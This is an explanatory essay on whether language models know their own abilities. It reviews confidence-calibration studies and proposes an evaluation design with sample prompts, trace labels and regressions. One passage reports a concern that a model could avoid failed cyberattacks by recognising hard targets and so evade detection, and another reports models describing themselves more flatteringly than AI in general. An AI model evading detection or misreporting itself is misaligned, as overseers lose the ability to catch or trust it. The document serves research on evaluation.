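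The researchers looked at questions on which one model answered yes and another answered no, to see whether the first did better. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when confidence and performance are unrelated. On general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, τ averaged only 0.037, and the correlation disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy. A difference in accuracy can produce a positive τ by itself, because if a weak model always answers no, a stronger model that answers yes will usually do better.

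On school competition problems from the MATH set, an apparent exception, confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would succeed. The effect was concentrated in pairs of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. In many of the cases behind the effect, the reasoning model had solved the problem when asked whether it could. Moran and Whiting identified these attempts with a program that looked for calculations, numbered steps and phrases announcing a result. The attempts are direct evidence of the habit that Barkan and colleagues suspected but didn't count.

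Pairs of reasoning models showed no significant effect. The researchers expected this because both models could solve the problems, but that explanation seems incomplete. If both models had tried each problem and noticed when they failed, they should have been good at telling which of them would succeed. Perhaps their attempts seldom revealed their errors.

The researchers asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as each model's confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies.

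| AUROC for predicting the model's success | Its own confidence | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, Omni-MATH | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, SciCode | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| GPT-4o, SQuAD | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Gemini Flash, LegalBench | 0.474 | 0.532 |

Average confidence across models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did in six of the seven cases. This counts against strong self-knowledge, but averaging reduces noise, so the average could predict better even if each model's confidence contained a little information about its own abilities.

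Comparing the model with a single outsider is fairer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about the same. The two models may have scored equally only because neither had learned much that would show up in this measure.

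Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that agreement between models can hide self-knowledge, as it nearly does in the example of A and B. They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model read a question. Some probes predicted whether the model they read would succeed, and others predicted whether a different model would. The models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the full question sets, probes predicted a model's success little or no better from its own activations than from another model's.

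On the disputed questions, the own-model probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was small. In a version that added a larger model as a possible outsider, the advantage on TriviaQA ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The printed differences imply that Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53 on these questions and the best outside probe about 0.50, or chance.

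Part of this gap could come from a disadvantage for the outside probe, because signs that its own model will succeed are misleading on every disputed question. But the probe would have this disadvantage only if at least one of the models had some private information about its own success.

The advantage on factual questions grew through the models' layers, which Ashuach and colleagues think is consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory. If so, the private information may come from silently recalling the answer. The best evidence that models have information specific to themselves would then come from questions they can answer without writing anything, and those are the questions where it is hardest to rule out that they judged an answer they had already found.

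The newest models don't clearly do better. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning, along with six smaller models. In one test, the models saw exam questions from various subjects and predicted how often they would answer correctly. A model's predictions about itself correlated with its results at 0.43 on average. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with those results almost as well, at 0.40, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated better, at 0.62.

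However, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model. The models found the same subjects hard, so the test could detect hardly any self-knowledge. The other eight tests, which covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback or breaking rules, provide better evidence because models differed more on several of them. Across all nine tests, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general.

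### Famous subjects and known facts

One cue that models could share is how famous a question's subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* tested eight models on 200 factual questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, measured by Wikipedia page views. The models reasoned step by step and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Across all the questions, confidence correlated with the subject's fame at 0.305. This came entirely from the difference between famous subjects, where models tended to give a confidence of 5, and obscure ones, where they tended to give a 3. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame (a correlation of −0.005) and correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had answered the same question correctly beforehand. Knowing the answer thus explained about 2% of the variation in confidence among these subjects.

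GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with the subject's fame (0.312) than with whether the model knew the fact (0.211), while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.384 and 0.387. These figures include both groups of questions, so the correlation with knowing the fact is partly an effect of fame as well, because models know more about famous subjects.

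The experiment probably understates the models' self-knowledge. The prompt included a document that gave a false answer, which may have affected the ratings, and a five-point scale leaves little room for fine distinctions. One Gemini model gave the top rating 91% of the time. The models also gave their ratings after step-by-step reasoning rather than in advance. Still, the result resembles experiments on people in which familiarity with a question raised the feeling of knowing without improving recall. Fame is also the kind of surface cue that Ackerman tried to remove before measuring self-knowledge.

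### What an outsider can read in the trace

The outsiders in these comparisons did not see the model's reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) showed an outsider the reasoning trace to test whether a model's stated confidence comes from an internal sense of uncertainty or only from the possibilities it considers while reasoning. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, the distilled Qwen model also used in Yoon's and Zeng's studies, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics.

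The model gave an answer and then its confidence, either with no reasoning trace or after a trace of a set length. The researchers extended traces by adding "Wait," as Yoon and colleagues did. AUROC was 0.56 with no trace, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens, and 0.88 with longer traces. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy did not.

The researchers compared these scores with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. They sampled ten short answers to each question without reasoning, grouped those that meant the same, and calculated the entropy of the group sizes. Ten answers take more computation than one, so they also tested stated confidence after a reasoning trace that used about as many tokens as the ten answers together.

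| | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no trace | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 27% |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of trace | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 25% |

With similar computation, stated confidence performed almost as well as semantic entropy on factual questions but much worse on mathematics. However, the two methods were applied to different answers, and the reasoning model got more than twice as many mathematics questions right. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on privileged access either, since anyone who can sample the model's answers can calculate it.

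Podolak and Verma used GPT-4o-mini as the outside reader. It read the model's trace, listed the answers the model had considered, and predicted which one the model would give. The entropy of this prediction was the measure of the reader's uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC was 0.841 for the reader and 0.851 for the model's own confidence. They conclude that almost all of the information behind the model's confidence was in the trace.

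The reader was about as good at spotting errors, but it didn't closely reproduce the model's confidence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, so one ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The model's confidence may still have contained information that the reader missed.

The reader was also instructed to include the correct answer in its list of possible answers, even if the trace never mentioned it. If the model considered only one answer, the list held that answer and an "other" option, plus the correct answer if the model was wrong. The extra option could have raised the reader's uncertainty on exactly the questions the model got wrong, making the reader look better than it would have with the trace alone.

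The experiment gives no clear sign that the model had information about its chances beyond what was in its trace, but it doesn't rule this out. The 0.56 with no trace doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that the model had no hidden information about its uncertainty, because a model may fail to report information that it has. Kale's probes, which used activations from before the answer, predicted success better than the models' own statements did. In Yoon's study, the same DeepSeek model's confidence was well above chance on TriviaQA even without a trace.

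### When knowing the difficulty is enough

A forecast based only on difficulty can still be very useful. In the example of A and B, it had an AUROC of 0.92, which would help someone decide which of the 100 questions to give to A. The team with an overnight coding job only needs to know whether the job will probably succeed. The dangers that Barkan and colleagues describe don't depend on self-knowledge either, because a model that avoids failed cyberattacks by recognising hard targets is as difficult to catch as one that knows its own weaknesses.

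Moran and Whiting accept part of this argument. Models' results varied mainly along a single scale of difficulty, so confidence should in principle follow a shared sense of difficulty. But the models judged difficulty poorly where it mattered, on the questions that divided them. On SQuAD, the difficulty implied by their confidence correlated with actual difficulty at 0.59, but at only 0.23 once the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

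Training on other models' results can improve on this. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on graded answers from eight models. It predicted whether each model's answers were correct better than predictors trained on that model alone, by 0.041 in AUROC on average. If a user could accept errors in at most 5% of answers, its scores let them keep 30% more of Llama 3 70B's answers than Llama's own confidence did. Llama had no comparable training, and the Qwen model saw the answers as well as the questions, so the improvement is in checking finished answers. Still, the results show that a good confidence score can come from a model other than the one that answered the question.

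If a model's forecast reflects only general difficulty, that is an argument against asking the model about itself, because an evaluator could get the same information from another model's results or from a question about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that the general question also drew less flattering answers, with models predicting higher rates of harmful behaviour for AI agents in general than for themselves.

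Choosing between models requires more than knowing how difficult each question is. At least one of A and B can answer 80 of the 100 questions, but forecasts based only on difficulty don't show which model to use when only one of them can answer, so choosing at random would give about 60 right answers. With the partial self-knowledge in the example, sending each question to the more confident model would raise this to about 68, if the errors in the two models' confidence are independent.

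A question's general difficulty also doesn't help predict how a model with unusual abilities will do. For example, if a developer has removed a model's knowledge of some subject, a forecast based on what most models can do will be wrong on the questions that the removal affects.

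## How to design and analyse an evaluation that separates the two

Suppose an evaluator has a reasoning model with a visible trace and 200 competition mathematics problems, and wants to know whether the model can forecast its success or only judge answers it has already worked out. Published studies have used most of the steps below, but none of the studies described above combined them. Three steps are proposals without a direct precedent in those studies: testing every combination of thinking settings for the confidence question and the task, sorting traces by how far the model got with the problem, and regressing confidence on whether the trace's answer was right.

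### Problems, prompts and repeated runs

The evaluator first has to decide which kind of confidence to measure, because that determines whether to compare the model's reported confidence with its success rate over repeated runs or with the outcome of a single run.

The problems should be too long for the model to solve silently, and they should vary in difficulty. Suppose the model, with thinking on, solves 80 of them in 90% of runs, 40 in 50% of runs and 80 in 10% of runs. The 40 it solves half the time are the most informative, because they produce plenty of both right and wrong runs. Kale also selected questions by outcome, so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set.

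Finding such problems requires a pilot, but ten runs per problem can mislead. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it in exactly five of ten runs about 10% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose the problems using one set of runs and estimate their success rates using another.

A prompt for confidence in advance could read:

> Below is a mathematics problem. Do not work on it now or look for its answer. Suppose you attempted it 100 times in separate conversations, with extended thinking turned on and no tools. In how many of those attempts would your final answer be correct? Judge only from the kind of problem it is. Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

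A prompt for confidence after the fact could read:

> Below are a mathematics problem, your reasoning and your final answer. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that the final answer is correct? You may check the reasoning first. End your reply with the number.

The target is a success rate, so the advance prompt asks how many attempts out of 100 would succeed. It also states the thinking setting for the task. Barkan and colleagues' single-step prompt did not specify this setting, but their contracting prompt specified "a single generation with no chain-of-thought".

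The advance prompt leaves out Barkan's warning about a costly mistake and Kale's instruction to consider the number of steps, since either might lead a model to start planning a solution. With thinking off, the evaluator can also make the model give its confidence number first. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) ended its prompts with "Accuracy prediction:" and had the model continue from there. It used no chat template, so the model treated the cue as text to complete. With a chat model, the evaluator has to put the cue at the start of the model's reply.

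The advance question and the task should be in separate conversations, as in Barkan's single-step experiment. Otherwise the stated confidence could influence the answer.

The evaluator then runs the task ten times per problem in each thinking setting. Finlay and colleagues point out that a success rate estimated this way applies to the current model and is not a fixed property of the problem. It also depends on the thinking setting. In *Think or Not?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-32B answered 81.1% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with thinking and 68.0% without, so a perfect forecast for one setting would be off by an average of 13 points for the other.

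The confidence question needs repeating too. *I-CALM* (2026) made ten independent calls per question and took the median stated confidence, to reduce the effect of unstable outputs. Here the evaluator should keep all ten numbers, because their variation on a single problem is evidence about how the model produced them. A temperature of zero, which both Kale and Moran and Whiting used, would remove most of that variation.

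### Four combinations of thinking settings

Thinking can be on or off at the confidence question, and on or off at the task. That gives four cells:

| | Task with thinking off | Task with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence question with thinking off** | The model forecasts its own results under the same conditions | The model forecasts the results of a more capable version of itself |
| **Confidence question with thinking on** | The model may solve the problem first, using an aid it won't have at the task | The model may solve the problem first, under the same conditions as at the task |

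Because the prompt names the task's setting, each cell needs its own confidence requests. Ten repeats require 8,000 confidence requests and 4,000 task runs. Rating every answer afterwards would add 4,000 requests.

Barkan's single-step experiment belongs in the top left cell, which gives the cleanest forecasts.

In the top right cell, the model has to judge both how hard the problem is and how much thinking will help. Suppose it solves a problem in 20% of runs without thinking and 70% with thinking. If it states 60% whichever setting the prompt names, its forecast is 40 points too high for the setting without thinking and 10 points too low for the setting with it. The evaluator can detect that the model ignored the setting by subtracting the top left forecast from the top right one and comparing the difference with the real gain from thinking. AUROC may not reveal the mistake, since thinking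 can raise the success rate on every problem without changing how the problems rank.

That difference would also be useful in practice. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) tested a method in which the model answers directly, then answers again with reasoning if its confidence in the direct answer is low. But low confidence in a direct answer doesn't show that reasoning would help, and the second run is wasted if the model fails either way. Two forecasts, one for answering directly and one for answering with reasoning, could identify such problems.

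In the bottom left cell, a model that works out an answer in its trace before stating its confidence will tend to give a high number, then fail when it has to do the problem without a trace. If overconfidence is greatest on the problems where thinking helps most, that would suggest contamination, though a model that ignored the named setting would also be overconfident on the same problems.

The bottom right cell represents how people ordinarily use reasoning models. Contamination is hardest to see here, because an attempt in the confidence trace and an attempt at the task will often end the same way.

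A difference between the rows may not come from the trace alone. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", notes that the thinking switch can also change the template or system prompt around the question. For a cleaner comparison, the study kept the weights and template the same and stopped the trace after a set number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048. An evaluator with an open model could do the same when asking the confidence question. If confidence begins to depend on the trace's answer only when the limit is long enough for the model to solve the problem, the attempt to solve it is the likely reason.

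### Labelling the traces

A person or a model must then read and label each confidence trace. The examples in the table use 48 × 73 − 1,259 because a competition problem would take too much space.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | The trace restates the problem or discusses its type or difficulty, with no step towards the answer | "One product and one subtraction, which models rarely miss" |
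| Partial attempt | The trace has at least one step specific to this problem, such as a calculation or a chosen method, but no answer to the question | "50 × 73 is 3,650, so take off 146" |
| Full attempt | The trace gives an answer to the question, right or wrong, even if the model later withdraws it | "3,504 − 1,259 = 2,245" |

Earlier studies made similar distinctions for other purposes. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying reasoning traces, separates restating a problem and defining the goal from breaking the problem into steps and solving them, and labels the first complete answer separately. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a judge model to mark the sentences in which a model commits to an answer. The judge first identified which quantity the problem asked for, to avoid mistaking an intermediate result for the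 answer. The same step would help here, since 3,504 is the answer to only part of the sum.

*Thinking Inertia* is a good template for the procedure. Its judge saw only the question and the text before the answer, and was not told which model wrote the text or whether the answer was right. The judge also had to quote the words that supported its label, which makes each decision easy to check. An evaluation of confidence should also hide the stated number, because a judge who sees "97%" may be more inclined to find a solution in the text.

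However, its rule that a bare statement of the answer doesn't count as reasoning would be wrong for this purpose. An evaluation of confidence has to count a trace that says only "That's Glasgow" as a full attempt, because the model has an answer to judge.

Two people should independently label a sample, perhaps 200 of the traces, and the evaluator should report how far they agree with each other and with the judge. Raw agreement can flatter the raters when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

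$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 180 of 200 traces, and each labels 70% as full attempts, 20% as partial and 10% as none. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, compared with raw agreement of 0.90. The 98.8% agreement in *Thinking Inertia* is raw, and it includes 198 of the 600 responses that had no text to judge and automatically counted as agreement. Agreement on the other 402 was about 98.2%, still very high.

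Discarding every trace with an attempt and scoring the rest can badly distort the sample, because a model may attempt some problems more readily than others. Suppose it makes a full attempt in 90% of traces on the 80 easy problems, 60% on the 40 middle ones and 30% on the 80 hard ones, and never makes a partial attempt. Of the 2,000 traces in a cell, 800 would remain: 80 on easy problems, 160 on middle ones and 560 on hard ones. The average success rate would be 50% for the full set but 26% for the remaining traces. A model that stated 50% every time would then seem overconfident by 24 points.

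Giving each problem equal weight helps, but about 28 of the easy problems would have no traces left. The evaluator should therefore publish scores for all the traces alongside scores for those without attempts, and list the problems that dropped out. The evaluator should also set the exclusion rules before the main runs, as *Entertain, then Cancel* did.

### Forty problems solved in half of runs

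Traces with full attempts are useful as well, because they allow a direct test of contamination. For each one, the evaluator records whether the last answer before the stated number was right. The 40 middling problems have 240 such traces. Suppose the answer was right in 120 of them and wrong in the other 120, with these results:

| Answer in the trace | Traces | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
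| Right | 120 | 85% |
| Wrong | 120 | 40% |

The 45-point gap means the stated number must depend on how the particular attempt went. The model solves each of these problems half the time, so a forecast based on the problem alone would average the same in both rows.

In practice, the success rates won't all be exactly one half. An estimate from *N* runs of a problem with success rate *q* has a standard error of

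$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

which is about 0.16 for ten runs at a rate of one half. Problems that look evenly balanced may therefore differ, and a model that knew their true rates would state somewhat higher numbers where it more often succeeds. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.16 around one half, perfect knowledge of them would produce a gap of 4 × 0.16², or about 10 points. The other 35 would still need explaining.

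A regression extends the test to all 200 problems. Let *s_ij* be the confidence stated in trace *j* on problem *i*, let *a_ij* be 1 if that trace's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let *q̂_i* be the success rate from separate task runs. Then, across the traces with full attempts,

$$s_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{q}_i + \gamma\,a_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

For a perfect forecaster that ignored its attempt, β would be 1 and γ would be 0. The invented data follow α = 0.35, β = 0.10 and γ = 0.45:

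| Success rate | Confidence, trace right | Confidence, trace wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 44% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 81% | 36% | 40.5% |

The averages in the last column rise steadily with the success rate, by 55 points from problems the model never solves to problems it always solves. Of those 55 points, 45 come from the attempts, and 10 remain once the regression accounts for them. The averages alone would therefore overstate how well the model can tell which problems it can solve. Averaging repeated answers adds to this overstatement, because ten attempts at a problem together give a good estimate of how often the model solves it.

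In the closest published precedent, Ackerman controlled for surface cues when analysing delegation choices. Adding the trace's answer as a control applies the same idea to a different confounder.

Noise in *q̂* can make a forecast seem to depend on the attempt when it doesn't. When the success rate is poorly measured, *a* partly reflects what the model knows about the problem. With ten runs per problem, a perfect forecaster that ignored every attempt would still show a γ of about 0.08 in this example. With 40 runs, it would be about 0.02. The noise also adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* to the forecast's expected squared error. On a problem the model solves half the time, a perfect forecast would score 0.025 on average with ten runs, instead of 0. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting *q̂*(1 − *q̂*)/(*N* − 1) from the squared error.

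Comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem avoids the false alarm, because it doesn't use the success rate. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, introduced a score for such comparisons called within-question discrimination. It takes every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right one has higher confidence:

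$$\text{WQD} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pairs}}}\sum_q\;\sum_{r \in R_q^+}\;\sum_{r' \in R_q^-}\mathbf{1}\bigl(c(r) > c(r')\bigr)$$

*R_q⁺* and *R_q⁻* are the right and wrong responses to question *q*, and *c* is the confidence in each. The formula as printed gives ties no credit, but an evaluator of forecasts should give them half credit. Then a model that states the same confidence for every response to a problem scores 0.5.

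Taubenfeld and colleagues wanted a high score because they were using confidence to choose among 30 sampled answers to a question. For confidence reported in advance, a score clearly above 0.5 is a warning. They also show why the usual scores miss the difference. If a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states those figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. This is a flaw in confidence reported after answering, but it is correct behaviour for confidence reported in advance.

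A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the model ignored its attempt. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 scored only 56.1% across nine models without long reasoning traces, even though every model was rating an answer it had just produced. *Confidence Comes from Experience*, a newer paper, reports a stronger result. With difficulty held constant, stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over four models and nine benchmarks. A model that never notices its errors might state 90% after every finished solution, which would give a γ of zero. The evaluator can detect this case only by comparing traces with and without an attempt on the same problem.

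The trace may contain useful information even when γ is small. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of the text in which models considered their confidence. On three of six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no judgments.

Traces on the same problem aren't independent, so 240 traces on 40 problems provide less evidence than 240 traces on 240 problems. Confidence intervals should come from repeatedly resampling whole problems, not single traces.

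### When the trace is hidden

When the trace is hidden, the evaluator can't apply the labels or the regression, but can usually see how many reasoning tokens the model used. The simplest check is to compare, for each problem, the median token count for the confidence question with the median for the task. If the model typically uses 2,400 tokens to solve a problem and 2,100 to forecast whether it can, it has probably solved the problem both times. If it uses 120 for the forecast, it can't have written out a solution of the usual length.

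Token counts in between are hard to interpret. A task trace often continues well past the first answer while the model checks its work, so 900 tokens might be enough for a full attempt without the checking.

A correlation between the two counts across problems is also not enough to show that a model solved the problems. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found a moderate correlation between the length of models' solutions and problem difficulty. A model might likewise write more about a hard problem when it is only assessing it.

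No single token-count threshold will suit every model. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after reasoning. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, while several open models reasoned for longer. An evaluator could label an open model's visible traces to see which token counts correspond to full attempts at the problem, but the result might not apply to a model whose trace is hidden.

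The spread of repeated confidence numbers is another clue, and measuring it doesn't require a trace. If the model in the example solved every problem first and stated exactly the averages in the table, its ten numbers would have a standard deviation of about 22 points on the half-solved problems and 13 or 14 on the others. A forecast made from the problem alone is less likely to jump between 85% and 40%. This clue is also only suggestive, since a model may be less consistent on middling problems just because they are harder to judge.

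### What to report

A reader needs the following to tell what the numbers measure:

- the kind of confidence the evaluation targets, with the full prompts
- the model version, temperature and thinking setting for both the confidence question and the task
- the number of runs per problem, and the success rates in each setting
- the share of traces with each label at each level of difficulty, and the agreement between raters
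- ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all traces and for those without attempts, and the number of problems left in the smaller set
- the gap in confidence between right and wrong traces on the same problem, with its interval
- for hidden traces, the reasoning-token counts for both requests.
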